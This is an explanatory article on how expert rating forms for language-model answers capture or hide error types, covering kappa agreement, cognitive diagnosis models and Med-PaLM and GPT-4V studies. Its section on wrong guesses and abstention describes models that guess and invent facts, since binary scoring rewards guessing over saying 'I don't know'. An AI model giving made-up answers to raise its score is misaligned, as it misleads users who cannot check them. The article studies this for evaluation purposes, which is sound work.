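# Yes-or-no and graded expert ratings of language-model answers: which error types each can tell apart

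## What are experts asked to judge in a model's answer?

A language model is a computer program, trained on large amounts of text, that writes answers to users' questions. A paragraph of medical advice or a summary of research is much harder to check than the answer to a question with one short solution, so researchers ask physicians, scientists and other experts to read and rate these more complex answers.

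Experts notice errors that other readers miss. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) had scientists examine a model's answers about their own papers. One question was about the trial runs of a microphone array before regular use. A model developer noted that the answer lacked detail. The scientist saw that it left out the main early test, and recorded a chronology error as well as a gap.

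Other people learn what the expert noticed only through the rating form. Much of it can be lost, whether the form allows one yes-or-no verdict, a grade, or separate ratings of several qualities.

### Three kinds of error

In *Can large language models reason about medical questions?*, Liévin, Hother and colleagues (2022) expected a model to need three skills to answer medical exam questions: understanding the question and any text supplied with it, recalling knowledge that the text does not contain, and carrying out non-trivial steps of reasoning. A model can fail at any of the three.

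In a comprehension error, the answer shows that the model misread the question or the material given with it. *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (2025) gives the example of a model that computes the area of a figure when asked for its perimeter. A retrieval error is a needed fact that is missing or wrong, as when a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia. A reasoning error is an inference that does not follow from the facts the answer relies on. For example, a model might correctly state that everyone with a certain disease runs a fever, then conclude that a patient with a fever must have the disease.

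Researchers do not all define error types the same way. *MMErroR* (2026), which tests whether models can diagnose faulty reasoning about images, counts a misapplied formula as a knowledge error, although one could just as well call it bad reasoning with a correct formula. *LLMEval-Fair* (2025) divides retrieval errors into knowledge the model lacks and statements that contradict established facts. Anyone comparing error counts between studies has to check these definitions first.

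One answer can also contain several errors. Liévin and colleagues recorded every kind of failure that appeared at least once. *LLMEval-Fair* gives each wrong answer a single label, using a fixed order of priority: gaps in subject knowledge first, then misunderstanding, then faulty logic. An answer with both a knowledge gap and a logical error therefore counts only as a knowledge gap, which must make reasoning errors look rarer than they are.

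### Two meanings of retrieval, and why the type of error matters

The word "retrieval" has two meanings in this literature, which causes some confusion. *Large language models encode clinical knowledge* (Singhal, Azizi and colleagues, 2023) uses "knowledge retrieval" to mean recall, where the model produces a fact it learned in training without looking anything up.

In document retrieval, software finds texts outside the model and gives them to the model to use in its answer. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) describes the usual steps. The software cuts the documents into chunks, fetches the chunks closest to the question, ranks those again by relevance and keeps only a few. The model then writes an answer from those few. A needed fact can be lost at any step before the model starts writing.

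The distinction matters because different errors need different fixes. A clearer question may be enough if the model misread the original, and someone can supply a fact the model lacked. Liévin and colleagues tried supplying facts by adding Wikipedia passages, found with a simple keyword search, to the exam questions. When the model answered without writing out its reasoning, its accuracy rose from 46.0% to 47.3% on US medical licensing questions and from 44.0% to 46.7% on Indian entrance exam questions. These small gains probably understate what better documents could do, because the search was crude.

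A model can fail to recall a fact for different reasons, which need different remedies. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) separated facts that a model has never stored from facts that it has stored but cannot produce when asked. It counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when prompted with the Wikipedia text that preceded it, and as known only if the model could also answer differently worded questions about it, including reversed ones. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the tested facts, yet failed to recall 25–33% of facts unless they could work through intermediate steps before answering. More training data would help with missing facts but does little for stored ones. Letting the models think first recovered 40–65% of the facts that they had stored but could not recall directly.

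*Doctor-RAG* (Jiao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that chooses how to repair a failed answer from a system that fetches documents. A diagnostic model first checks whether the fetched documents contained enough to answer the question. If they did, the fault lies in the reasoning, and the system reasons again from the last sound step with the same documents. If they did not, the diagnostic model checks the search query. If the query was good but brought back the wrong texts, the system rewords it and searches more widely. If the query itself was misguided, for example because it named the wrong person, a reasoning error caused the documents to be missing, and the system makes a new plan.

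Jiao and colleagues tested this on questions that require facts from several documents. With one common agent design and the model Qwen3-8B, targeted repair fixed 21.8% of failed attempts on average, compared with 12.2% when the system started over. Targeted repair also did better in the other five pairings of agent and model they tried, though most failures stayed unrepaired. These results make it plausible that knowing what went wrong helps, but they don't isolate the value of knowing the error type, because the diagnosis also located the error and some repairs brought in extra documents.

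### Levels and axes

The designer of an expert rating form chooses how many levels each rating has and, independently, how many axes the form has. A binary rating has two levels, such as correct and incorrect, while a graded rating has three or more ordered levels. An axis is a quality that experts score separately, such as completeness or reasoning.

The number of axes and the number of levels on each give four combinations. A single axis with two levels is a verdict of right or wrong. A single axis with more levels is an overall grade, such as a mark from 1 to 5. Several axes with two levels each make a checklist. Singhal and colleagues used one in which clinicians marked whether an answer showed any evidence of, for example, incorrect recall. Such yes-or-no items are evidence flags. Several axes with several levels each make a multi-scale form. In *Assessing The Potential Of Mid-Sized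 Language Models For Clinical QA* (Bolton, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), physicians rated every answer on six five-point scales.

Adding levels to a rating scale lets experts record severity, meaning how serious or numerous the errors are, but not error type. If a misread question and a wrong fact do equal damage, they get the same score whether the scale has five points or a hundred. Adding axes can record type, but only if the axes match the types in question. An axis for bias or potential harm may well be useful, but it doesn't show whether the model misread the question.

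### One answer, rated four ways

An example from Bolton and colleagues makes this more concrete. They gave health questions drawn from common web searches to four fairly small models, and one of the questions asked whether a weekly dose of 50,000 IUs of vitamin D is safe, and whether it can cause flatulence. (IU stands for international unit, a standard measure for vitamin doses.)

The model's printed answer doesn't directly address either half of the question. It opens with general remarks about vitamin D toxicity and deficiency, followed by a claim that people who take "50,000 IUs of vitamin D daily" may notice "increased stool volume (fecal incontinence)". It ends by suggesting that a healthcare provider might recommend an electrolyte supplement.

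In their published comments, the physicians called the mention of fecal incontinence erroneous. They judged the electrolyte advice correct for massive incontinence but out of place here. They thought the model had conflated two questions, whether vitamin D causes flatulence and how to manage massive incontinence or diarrhea. They considered the result a hallucination, meaning a plausible invention by a model, and linked it to the complexity of a multi-part question. They did not comment on the word "daily".

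Nor did they sort the faults into comprehension, retrieval and reasoning. The sorting that follows is an interpretation of their example, and a physician could dispute it:

- The user asked about a weekly dose and the model wrote about a daily one, which comes to seven times as much. That is a comprehension error.
- The fecal incontinence is a wrong fact, so a retrieval error, and specifically one of recall, because the model had no documents to draw on.
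- The electrolyte advice is an inference from a false premise, here a reasoning error.

The reasoning label is the least certain of these. Someone who had lost a lot of fluid might well need electrolytes, so a strict rater could call the inference sound and place the whole error in the premise. However, the model mentioned only increased stool volume, and its advice follows only if the physicians' word "massive" is added. The comprehension label is also doubtful, because the sentence about a daily dose could be a clumsy extra warning rather than a misreading.

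Suppose, however, that a rater accepts all three labels. Bolton and colleagues published no scores for this answer, so the scores in the table are illustrative. They use one of the study's scales, on which 5 means no medical errors, 4 means one, 3 means two, 2 means three, and 1 means four or more. In the bottom row, the rater scores each type of error separately on the same scale. The table also includes two invented answers for comparison.

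| Rating form | Vitamin D answer (one error of each type) | Invented answer with three wrong facts | Invented answer with one wrong fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| One axis, two levels | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| One axis, five levels | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Three axes, two levels | Comprehension, retrieval and reasoning errors | Retrieval error | Retrieval error |
| Three axes, five levels | Comprehension 4, retrieval 4, reasoning 4 | Comprehension 5, retrieval 2, reasoning 5 | Comprehension 5, retrieval 4, reasoning 5 |

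A single verdict gives all three answers the same rating. The five-point grade separates the answer with only one slip from the other two, but it gives the vitamin D answer the same grade as the one with three wrong facts, although they need quite different repairs. Flags distinguish the vitamin D answer from the other two, but don't show the difference between one wrong fact and three. Telling all three apart requires both levels and axes.

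These scores depend on the rater. Someone who counted only the two faults that the physicians discussed would give the vitamin D answer a 3 overall, and the strict rater would leave the reasoning flag blank. Raters can disagree in more places on a form with more boxes, so it matters how often they fill them in the same way.

### Measuring agreement with kappa

The obvious measure is the share of cases on which two raters agree. The trouble is that raters who guessed would also agree some of the time. Kappa corrects for this:

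kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Here Po is the observed share of agreement and Pe is the share expected by chance. The top of the fraction is the agreement the raters reached beyond chance, and the bottom is the most they could have reached beyond chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for agreement below chance.

*Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which two obstetricians, A and C, each classify 20 fetal heart rate recordings.

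| | C: abnormal | C: normal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: abnormal | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| A: normal | 3 | 11 | 14 |
| Total | 9 | 11 | 20 |

Obstetricians A and C agree on 6 + 11 = 17 recordings, so Po is 0.85. A calls 30% of the recordings abnormal and C calls 45% abnormal. If they assigned labels at random at these rates, both would choose "abnormal" in 0.30 × 0.45 = 0.135 of cases and "normal" in 0.70 × 0.55 = 0.385, so Pe is 0.52. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.69. Other definitions of chance agreement give 0.70 and 0.68 in this example.

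Correcting for chance matters most when an error is rare. If two experts each flag a reasoning error in 2 answers out of 20, but never in the same answer, they agree on 16 of the 20, or 80%. Chance alone would give 82% agreement, so kappa is about −0.11. Many papers describe kappa values from 0.41 to 0.60 as "moderate" and from 0.61 to 0.80 as "substantial", but these labels are a convention with no evidence behind the cut-offs.

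The basic kappa formula covers two raters who put each item into exactly one category. Ratings of error type often break both conditions, since a panel may have more than two experts and the vitamin D answer arguably belongs in three categories. *Measuring agreement among several raters* extends kappa to these cases.

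## Why can a yes-or-no verdict not show which step failed?

Two experts may agree perfectly on which of a model's answers are correct, with a kappa of 1, but their verdicts still don't show why the other answers are wrong. More careful raters would not help, because a yes-or-no form has nowhere to record the reason.

### One number and three unknowns

Suppose a model gets a question right only if it understands the question, has the facts it needs and reasons soundly from them. Let c, r and s be the chances that comprehension, retrieval and reasoning succeed. If the three succeed or fail independently of one another, then

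P(correct) = c × r × s

Experts who mark enough answers can estimate P(correct) as precisely as they like. But that gives them one number for three unknowns, and infinitely many combinations of c, r and s have the same product. Here are three invented models:

| | Comprehension | Retrieval | Reasoning | Share correct | Share correct if retrieval were 0.97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.599 | 0.894 |
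| Model B | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.599 | 0.599 |
| Model C | 0.843 | 0.843 | 0.843 | 0.599 | 0.689 |

Model A is weak at retrieval, Model B is weak at reasoning, and Model C is mediocre at everything. All three score 0.599. If a developer raises retrieval to 0.97, perhaps by adding a good search tool, Model A gains almost 30 percentage points, Model C gains 9, and Model B gains nothing because its retrieval was already that good. A developer who had only the scores could not tell which of these results to expect.

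The score does set some limits on c, r and s. Each must be at least 0.599, because no step can succeed less often than all three together. The weakest can't be above 0.843, or the product would be higher than 0.599. These limits tighten as models improve. At 97% correct, every step must succeed at least 97% of the time, so few failures remain to diagnose. The ambiguity matters most for middling scores, which hard tests tend to produce.

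A verdict on a single answer doesn't show which step failed either. The three steps can succeed or fail in eight combinations, and "incorrect" rules out only the one in which all three succeed. The most likely cause depends on the model. Retrieval fails in 87% of Model A's wrong answers but in only 7% of Model B's. A rater would already need to know r to choose between these figures.

### Lucky guesses and errors that cancel

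So far, a correct answer has at least meant that all three steps worked. On a multiple-choice test even that is doubtful, because a model can fail at a step and still pick the right option. If g is the chance of a right answer after a failure, then

P(correct) = crs + (1 − crs) × g

With four options and random guessing, g is 0.25, and the share of correct answers rises from 0.599 to 0.699 for each of the three models. About one in seven of those correct answers is a lucky guess.

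In practice g is a fourth unknown, and it can be far from 0.25. Yang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling GPT-4V's hidden challenges behind high accuracy on USMLE questions*, tested models on sample questions from the US medical licensing exam, 51 of which came with an image. GPT-4 could not process images, so it was given these questions without the images, and it still answered 33 of the 51 (65%) correctly. GPT-4V, which could process images, answered 44 correctly.

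Many of these questions may have been answerable from the text alone, without reading the image, but a grader who sees only the chosen option can't tell which ones. On 26 practice questions from a radiology exam, where the image presumably matters more, GPT-4 got 7 right and GPT-4V got 19.

Two errors can also cancel out. Imagine a question about a drug given at 2 mg per kilogram to a patient who weighs 70 kg, so the right dose is 140 mg. A model that misreads the weight as 35 kg and misremembers the dose as 4 mg per kilogram will also arrive at 140 mg. It has made a comprehension error and a retrieval error, but a rater who checks only the final figure will mark it correct.

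### Correct answers with flawed explanations

To find out how often correct answers come with faulty steps, someone has to read the explanations as well as the answers. Liévin and colleagues did this for text-only exam questions and found such cases. Jin, Chen and colleagues did the same for image questions in *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* (2024), on a larger scale and with a separate rating for each skill.

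The study used 207 questions from the Image Challenge, a multiple-choice quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The model was again GPT-4V, which is now several generations old. The prompt required a rationale in three sections: a description of the image ("Image comprehension"), useful facts that the question did not mention ("Recall of medical knowledge"), and reasoning from those two sections to an answer ("Step-by-step reasoning"). This layout made it much easier for a rater to locate an error.

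Nine physicians, each responsible for one specialty, rated every section as correct, partially correct or incorrect, and explained any rating below correct. While rating, they could see the journal's official answers and explanations.

GPT-4V chose the right option for 81.6% of the questions. The physicians scored 77.8% from memory, which was not statistically different from the model's score, and 95.2% when they could look things up. However, 35.5% of the model's correct answers came with a flawed rationale. Image comprehension was flawed in 27.2% of the correct answers, reasoning in 12.4% and recall in 8.9%. In one case, the model correctly diagnosed malignant syphilis but did not recognize that two skin lesions, shown from different angles, came from the same disease. In another, it chose the right condition but gave no sound reason for excluding a similar one.

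GPT-4V answered 169 questions correctly, but 60 of those answers had at least one flaw in the rationale. If "correct" had required both the right choice and a rationale without flaws, 109 answers would have counted, and the model would have scored 53% instead of 82%.

That stricter score would be harsh, because some of the flaws were small. Under the rating guidelines, an image description that missed only minor details counted as partially correct. The axes also overlapped. For full marks on recall, the model had to apply its knowledge to the question as well as state it, so poor reasoning could lower the recall rating. On the reasoning axis, the description of "incorrect" included "leading to an incorrect conclusion", so a right answer reached by terrible logic fits none of the three levels well.

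Jin and colleagues checked agreement by having additional physicians rate the 34 internal medicine cases. Kappa was 0.470 for image comprehension, 0.562 for recall and 0.698 for reasoning. These values are imprecise because there were so few cases, but raters agreed least on image comprehension, which also had the most flaws. The 27.2% figure for image comprehension is therefore probably the least certain in the study.

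Physicians who answered more of the quiz questions correctly also tended to find hidden flaws in a larger share of the model's answers. The rank correlation was 0.917, where 1 would mean that both measures put the physicians in the same order. Jin and colleagues suggest that physicians who can answer a question may also be better at spotting a flawed rationale. If so, the lower-scoring physicians missed some flaws, and 35.5% is an underestimate. But there were only nine physicians, and each rated different cases, so differences between specialties might explain the pattern.

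Yang and colleagues got a compatible result with a different rating form. They gave GPT-4V 150 image questions from AMBOSS, a question bank for medical students, and it answered 95 correctly. A doctor, a nurse and a medical student judged whether each explanation covered all the evidence that led to the answer. The explanations did so for 75 of the 95 correct answers but only 4 of the 55 wrong ones. About a fifth of the correct answers therefore had an incomplete explanation. This is weaker evidence of a failed step than Jin and colleagues' ratings, because a model may leave out a step that it got right.

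Both studies examined GPT-4V, so their percentages should not be applied to 2026 models. Test designers still guard against the problem. For example, the firm Artificial Analysis runs a test of legal work in which a document that passes every item on the rubric still gets no credit if a check against the source documents finds a material hallucination.

### Are the steps independent?

The product formula relies on the steps failing independently, which is unlikely. A model that misreads a question will probably then recall the wrong facts. A rare disease may be hard both to remember and to reason about.

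Jin and colleagues' percentages allow a rough test of whether the three types of flaw occur independently. Among the 169 correct answers, they correspond to 46 flaws in image comprehension, 15 in recall and 21 in reasoning, or 82 in total. If the types were independent, about 71 answers would have at least one flaw. Only 60 did, so the flaws were concentrated in fewer answers than expected.

One plausible reason the failures cluster is that the prompt told the model to base its reasoning on the first two sections, so an early mistake could spread. Another is the halo effect: a single physician rated all three sections, and their overall impression may have pulled the separate ratings together. The test also leaves out the wrong answers, and this selection can create some clustering by itself. The test result is evidence that the failures aren't independent, but it doesn't show that one caused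 another.

The formula still holds if the steps depend on one another, as long as r is redefined as the chance that retrieval succeeds when comprehension has succeeded, and s as the chance that reasoning succeeds when comprehension and retrieval both have. The product is then exact, but it still has three unknowns.

The forecast for a repair does change. Raising Model A's retrieval from 0.65 to 0.97 gives a score of 0.894 only if the model reasons as well about the newly available facts as about the old ones. If questions that need the new facts are harder, so that reasoning succeeds on 80% of them instead of 97%, the score rises only to 0.842. Even someone who knew all three numbers for a model could therefore overestimate the benefit of fixing one step.

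### What extra information can separate the skills?

School tests have the same problem, since a pupil who gets a fractions question wrong may lack any of several skills. Specialists in psychometrics, the science of measuring abilities with tests, developed cognitive diagnosis models to deal with it. These statistical models estimate which skills a test-taker has from a pattern of right and wrong answers. Each answer is still marked only right or wrong, but the models also use a table called the Q-matrix, which has a row for each question and a column for each skill, with a 1 wherever the question requires the skill.

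A basic version is the DINA model, short for "deterministic input, noisy 'and' gate". As Gu and Xu (2017), in *The Sufficient and Necessary Condition for the Identifiability and Estimability*, define it, each test-taker either has or lacks each skill. Someone who has every skill that a question requires answers it correctly unless they slip. Someone who lacks even one of them can only be right by guessing, and extra strength elsewhere does not make up for the gap. For each question, then,

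P(correct) = 1 − slip, for a test-taker with all the required skills

P(correct) = guess, for anyone else

The model does not assume that skills are independent. People who lack one skill may often lack another too.

Suppose the chance of a slip is 0.10 and the chance of a lucky guess is 0.25 on every question. Two models that each lack one skill would then have these chances of a correct answer:

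| What the question requires | Model that lacks retrieval | Model that lacks reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension, retrieval and reasoning | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Comprehension and retrieval, such as naming a drug's side effect | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| Comprehension and reasoning, with all the facts supplied | 0.90 | 0.25 |

A tester can tell the two models apart by asking a mix of questions that require different steps, even if each answer is only marked right or wrong. Asking more questions that require every step doesn't help. With a mix, the expert's work shifts from judging answers to judging which steps each question requires.

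The mixture has to meet certain conditions. Gu and Xu proved that researchers can recover the slip rates, the guess rates and the share of test-takers with each combination of skills if, and only if, the following are all true:

- For every skill, at least one question requires that skill and no other.
- At least three questions require each skill.
- After setting aside one single-skill question for each skill, no two skills are required by exactly the same remaining questions.

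If a test breaks these conditions, more data may not help. Gu and Xu simulated a ten-question test of two skills, with one question for each skill alone and eight that required both. This design breaks the third condition. With 100,000 simulated test-takers, two different sets of estimates fitted the answers equally well. The guess rate for the second question was about 20%, the true value, in one set and below 5% in the other.

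Under a literal reading of the first condition, tests cannot completely separate comprehension, retrieval and reasoning, because any question that tests retrieval also tests comprehension. Test designers can get close by wording questions so plainly that models rarely misinterpret them, and by supplying all the necessary facts when they want to test reasoning.

Some researchers have begun to apply these methods to language models. *From Scores to Skills* (2025) evaluates financial language models with a Q-matrix written by experts. To avoid needing experts to write one, Liu, Xu and Gu (2026), in *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models*, used software to group 903 hard mathematics questions by the similarity of their texts and solutions. They treated each of the 28 resulting groups as a skill. They then used a statistical procedure to revise the Q-matrix,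 based on which questions each of 2,765 language models had answered correctly. This is difficult because 28 skills allow more than 268 million possible skill profiles.

The 28 groups subdivide the test's seven official question types, so they sort questions by kind of mathematics and don't separate misreading from forgetting or bad inference. Cognitive diagnosis also describes the test-taker, so it may not show why a particular answer was wrong. If a model lacks two skills that a question requires, its profile doesn't show which one caused the wrong answer.

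Reporting separate scores for different kinds of questions is a much simpler way to use the same idea. HLE-Diamond, a refined version of the very hard test Humanity's Last Exam, has 1,000 questions, half testing mainly knowledge and half mainly reasoning. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported total scores of 68% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 64% for GPT-6 Astra. Both models scored 78% on the reasoning questions, but Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58% on the knowledge questions and GPT-6 Astra 50%, so the whole difference between their totals came from the knowledge questions. However, a reasoning question may also require facts, so a wrong answer to one is not necessarily a reasoning error.

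### Wrong guesses and "I don't know"

A yes-or-no verdict also doesn't show whether a model that couldn't recall a fact made one up or admitted that it didn't know. Neither response is a correct answer, so both score zero, but only the made-up fact can mislead the user.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* sorts responses into correct answers, errors and abstentions, where the model declines to guess. It compares two of the company's older models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The first, gpt-5-thinking-mini, abstained on 52% of the questions, while o4-mini abstained on 1%. Despite making far more errors, o4-mini answered slightly more questions correctly.

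Binary scoring rewards guessing over abstaining. A guess with probability p of being right scores p points on average, while an abstention scores zero, so even a wild guess raises the expected score. If a wrong answer instead loses one point, a guess scores p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, on average, which is positive only when the guess is more likely right than wrong.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test, built for Artificial Analysis, that uses this second rule. The test originally had 6,000 questions with short factual answers, in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The models had no search tools, so the test measures recall. They were told to answer only if confident. A model judge then classed each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, one question asked for the heating value of a type of coal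 coke to one decimal place, and the right answer was 24.8. An answer of "25" counted as partially correct, 28.0 as incorrect, and a reply that the model was not certain as not attempted.

Two of the measures that Jackson and colleagues define are

Net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

Hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The second measure, the hallucination rate, is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model failed to get fully right. It is easy to misread because the denominator excludes correct answers. A model with 90 correct answers, 6 wrong ones and 4 abstentions has a hallucination rate of 60%, although only 6% of its responses were false. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol.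 These rates do not mean that more than half of the models' responses were false.

The rate can show progress that accuracy does not measure. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy.

The measures can also rank models in different orders. The table combines results from two Artificial Analysis sources, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which is the current version of the test, and *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The approximate figures are calculated from the published ones by subtraction and division.

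| | Correct | Incorrect | Partially correct or not attempted | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | about 10% | about 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 4–5% | 37–38% | 11% | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | about 2% | about 50% | 4% | 46 |

Claude Fable 5.1 scored ten points higher than Gemini 4 Carbon on accuracy but also gave roughly five times as many wrong answers. Gemini 4 Carbon looks like the safer choice for someone who can't check the answers, though Claude Fable 5.1's extra correct answers may be worth having for a user who checks every one.

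The net score penalizes wrong answers, but it is still a single number, so models with different results can get the same score. Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon both have a net score of 46, although Claude answered 20 percentage points more of the questions correctly and Gemini made about a tenth as many errors.

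## What do separate yes-or-no flags for each skill show, and what do they hide?

One way to find out why a model's answers are wrong is to ask a separate yes-or-no question about each skill. Liévin and colleagues did this with six flags. Three record any sign of correct comprehension, recall and reasoning, one for each skill, and the other three record any sign of failure at the same skills.

### Fifty rationales, read by one expert

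The study used 50 rationales that InstructGPT, an OpenAI model older than ChatGPT, wrote for US medical licensing questions. One of the researchers, a medical expert, read them all. A single sign was enough to raise a flag, so a rationale could receive both flags for the same skill.

One question was which factor pointed most strongly to a poor prognosis for a nine-year-old boy with leukemia and a fever. The right answer was a chromosomal abnormality. In one attempt, the model listed the facts of the case accurately, stated that several were risk factors for infection, and concluded that the boy's age was "therefore" the strongest sign of a poor prognosis. On a plain reading, the list is evidence of correct comprehension and the conclusion is evidence of incorrect reasoning, because the risk of infection gives no reason to single out his age. A rater could also see a comprehension error,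 since the model seems to have switched from the prognosis to the cause of the fever. In another attempt, the model chose the right option just after writing that all the factors indicated a poor prognosis, which gives no reason to prefer one of them.

These are the expert's totals:

| Flag | 16 right answers | 34 wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct comprehension | 16 | 29 |
| Correct recall | 14 | 22 |
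| Correct reasoning | 15 | 20 |
| Incorrect comprehension | 1 | 17 |
| Incorrect or insufficient knowledge | 4 | 25 |
| Incorrect reasoning | 2 | 29 |

The flags for failure separate right answers from wrong ones much better than the flags for success. Incorrect reasoning appeared in 85% of the wrong answers and 13% of the right ones, a gap of 73 percentage points. The gap for correct reasoning was only 35 points, because most of the wrong answers also contained a correct reasoning step. The failure flags also had larger gaps than the success flags for recall (49 points against 23) and comprehension (44 against 15). Rater bias may explain part of the difference, since anyone who knows the chosen option is wrong has a good reason to look for the mistake.

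The expert also judged 16 of the 34 wrong rationales (47%) to be inconclusive, meaning that the model couldn't narrow the options down to one. None of the six flags records this failure, which can occur even when every statement is true and every step is valid.

### How much the errors overlap

The totals don't show which errors occurred together, but they do set a minimum. If *a* out of *N* answers have one flag and *b* have another, then at least *a* + *b* − *N* have both. Among the 34 wrong answers:

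- At least 29 + 25 − 34 = 20 had both a reasoning error and a knowledge error.
- At least 20 + 29 − 34 = 15 contained both correct and incorrect reasoning.
- At least 3 had errors of all three types. There were 71 error flags in total, and 34 answers with two each would account for only 68.

The 34 wrong answers had 71 skill failures in total, so each failed on about 2.1 of the three skills on average. A form that allowed only one main error per answer would have lost information about at least 20 of the 34.

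The same arithmetic works for the 16 right answers. They had seven error flags in total, four of them for knowledge, so between four and seven of the answers had some flaw. That is 25% to 44%, which includes the 35.5% that Jin and colleagues later found for GPT-4V.

The overlap between knowledge errors and reasoning errors is weak evidence that either caused the other. Both were so common among the wrong answers that about 21 answers would have had both even if the two had occurred independently. A rater who marks a wrong fact and a bad inference also doesn't record which came first, or whether the model would have reasoned well from the right fact.

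At most five of the wrong answers were free of reasoning errors. Supplying missing facts could therefore fix many of the others only if the lack of those facts had led to the bad reasoning. This may be one reason why adding Wikipedia passages helped the model so little.

With one rater and 50 rationales, the exact ranking of the errors is not reliable. Reasoning errors outnumbered knowledge errors by only four answers, too few to show that reasoning was the weaker skill. The finding that most wrong answers failed in several ways is more reliable, because changing a few flags would not overturn it.

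### From exam questions to health advice

Singhal and colleagues used six flags of the same kind to evaluate Med-PaLM, Google's medical model. They credit the approach to Feng, Khetan and colleagues (2022), who in *CHARD* trained small language models to complete sentences about why, for example, exercise is a risk factor for a certain chest condition. But in that study's human evaluation, two crowd workers compared explanations in pairs and chose the better one for medical accuracy, informativeness and readability. Med-PaLM's flags look much more like those Liévin and colleagues had published about five months earlier, which cover the same three skills and pair success with failure in the same way.

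The Med-PaLM form defines evidence of correct recall as "mention of a relevant and/or correct fact" and evidence of incorrect recall as "mention of an irrelevant and/or incorrect fact". Read literally, these definitions count a true but irrelevant fact as both. A missing fact counts as neither, and raters recorded it under a separate item on missing content. But Liévin and colleagues' knowledge flag included insufficient knowledge, so the two sets of recall figures measure different things.

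Singhal and colleagues chose 140 health questions like those the public asks and collected three answers to each, one from a clinician, one from Flan-PaLM (a general Google model trained to follow instructions) and one from Med-PaLM. Nine clinicians in the US, the UK and India rated the answers without knowing their source. Each answer got only one rating, so a strict or lenient rater could shift the results. The rating form had 12 items, including scientific consensus, possible harm, missing content and bias.

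The percentages of answers with each of the six flags were:

| Flag | Flan-PaLM | Med-PaLM | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct comprehension | 90.5% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| Correct recall | 76.3% | 95.4% | 97.8% |
| Correct reasoning | 85.7% | 93.5% | 97.7% |
| Incorrect comprehension | 9.2% | 5.0% | 2.3% |
| Incorrect recall | 23.1% | 16.9% | 3.6% |
| Incorrect reasoning | 14.3% | 10.1% | 2.3% |

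These figures are accurate to within a few percentage points at best. For example, a later paper on Med-PaLM's successor reuses the same ratings but reports that 93.6% of Med-PaLM's answers showed correct comprehension.

Recall shows why it helps to have both flags. Med-PaLM's rate of correct recall was within 2.4 percentage points of the clinicians' rate, but its rate of incorrect recall was almost five times theirs. By the overlap rule, at least 12% of Med-PaLM's answers contained both a right fact and a wrong or irrelevant one. If raters had only been asked whether the model recalled medical facts well, they would have had to give each of these mixed answers a single yes or no.

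The recall flag records what an answer mentions, so the rate of correct recall can rise without the model knowing much more medicine. It rose from 76.3% for Flan-PaLM to 95.4% for Med-PaLM. To make Med-PaLM, the researchers left Flan-PaLM itself unchanged and trained only a short numerical prefix to its prompts, using 40 example questions and answers from clinicians. Forty answers can't teach a model much medicine, so they more likely taught it to write down more of what it had already stored.

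For comprehension and reasoning, the raters may not have used the two flags separately. Flan-PaLM's two reasoning flags add up to 100.0% and its two comprehension flags to 99.7%, as if most raters had treated each pair as one question with opposite answers. In Liévin and colleagues' 50 rationales, where the expert often raised both flags, the pairs total 126% to 132%. Totals near 100% could also arise if the answers with both flags balanced those with neither. But the same thing happened for the clinicians' answers, and Med-PaLM's pairs were also close to 100%, except for recall at 112%. Perhaps raters can easily point to one right fact and one wrong fact in an answer, but judge comprehension and reasoning for the answer as a whole.

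### Missing content and incorrect content

Two of the other items gave the most useful result. Important information was missing from 47.6% of Flan-PaLM's answers and 15.3% of Med-PaLM's, not far from the clinicians' 11.1%. But the share of answers with incorrect or inappropriate content rose from 16.1% for Flan-PaLM to 18.7% for Med-PaLM, compared with 1.4% for clinicians.

Singhal and colleagues suggest that the extra training made the answers more detailed, so they omitted less but had more room for mistakes. Their examples make this plausible. When asked whether stress causes nosebleeds, a clinician wrote two sentences about raised blood pressure, and the rater considered the answer incomplete. Med-PaLM's answer was several times longer and repeated a claim about blood clotting.

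The fall in omissions is far too large to be due to chance, but the rise in incorrect content is about four answers out of 140, which chance could easily produce. The safer conclusion is that Med-PaLM became much more complete without becoming more accurate. A single overall rating would probably have shown only that it had improved.

For these two items, raters also gave some information about severity by marking whether the problem had little or great clinical significance. Omissions of great significance fell from 19.6% to 6.4% of answers, while incorrect content of great significance rose from 8.3% to 10.7%. On the separate harm item, raters judged that 5.9% of Med-PaLM's answers could lead to harm, compared with 5.7% of the clinicians' answers. A reader who saw only the harm ratings would conclude that the model had caught up with clinicians, although it looks far behind them on incorrect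 content.

### What "any evidence" hides

On each of the six skill flags, one slip counts the same as many. Bolton and colleagues criticized yes-or-no ratings for this and used five-point scales instead.

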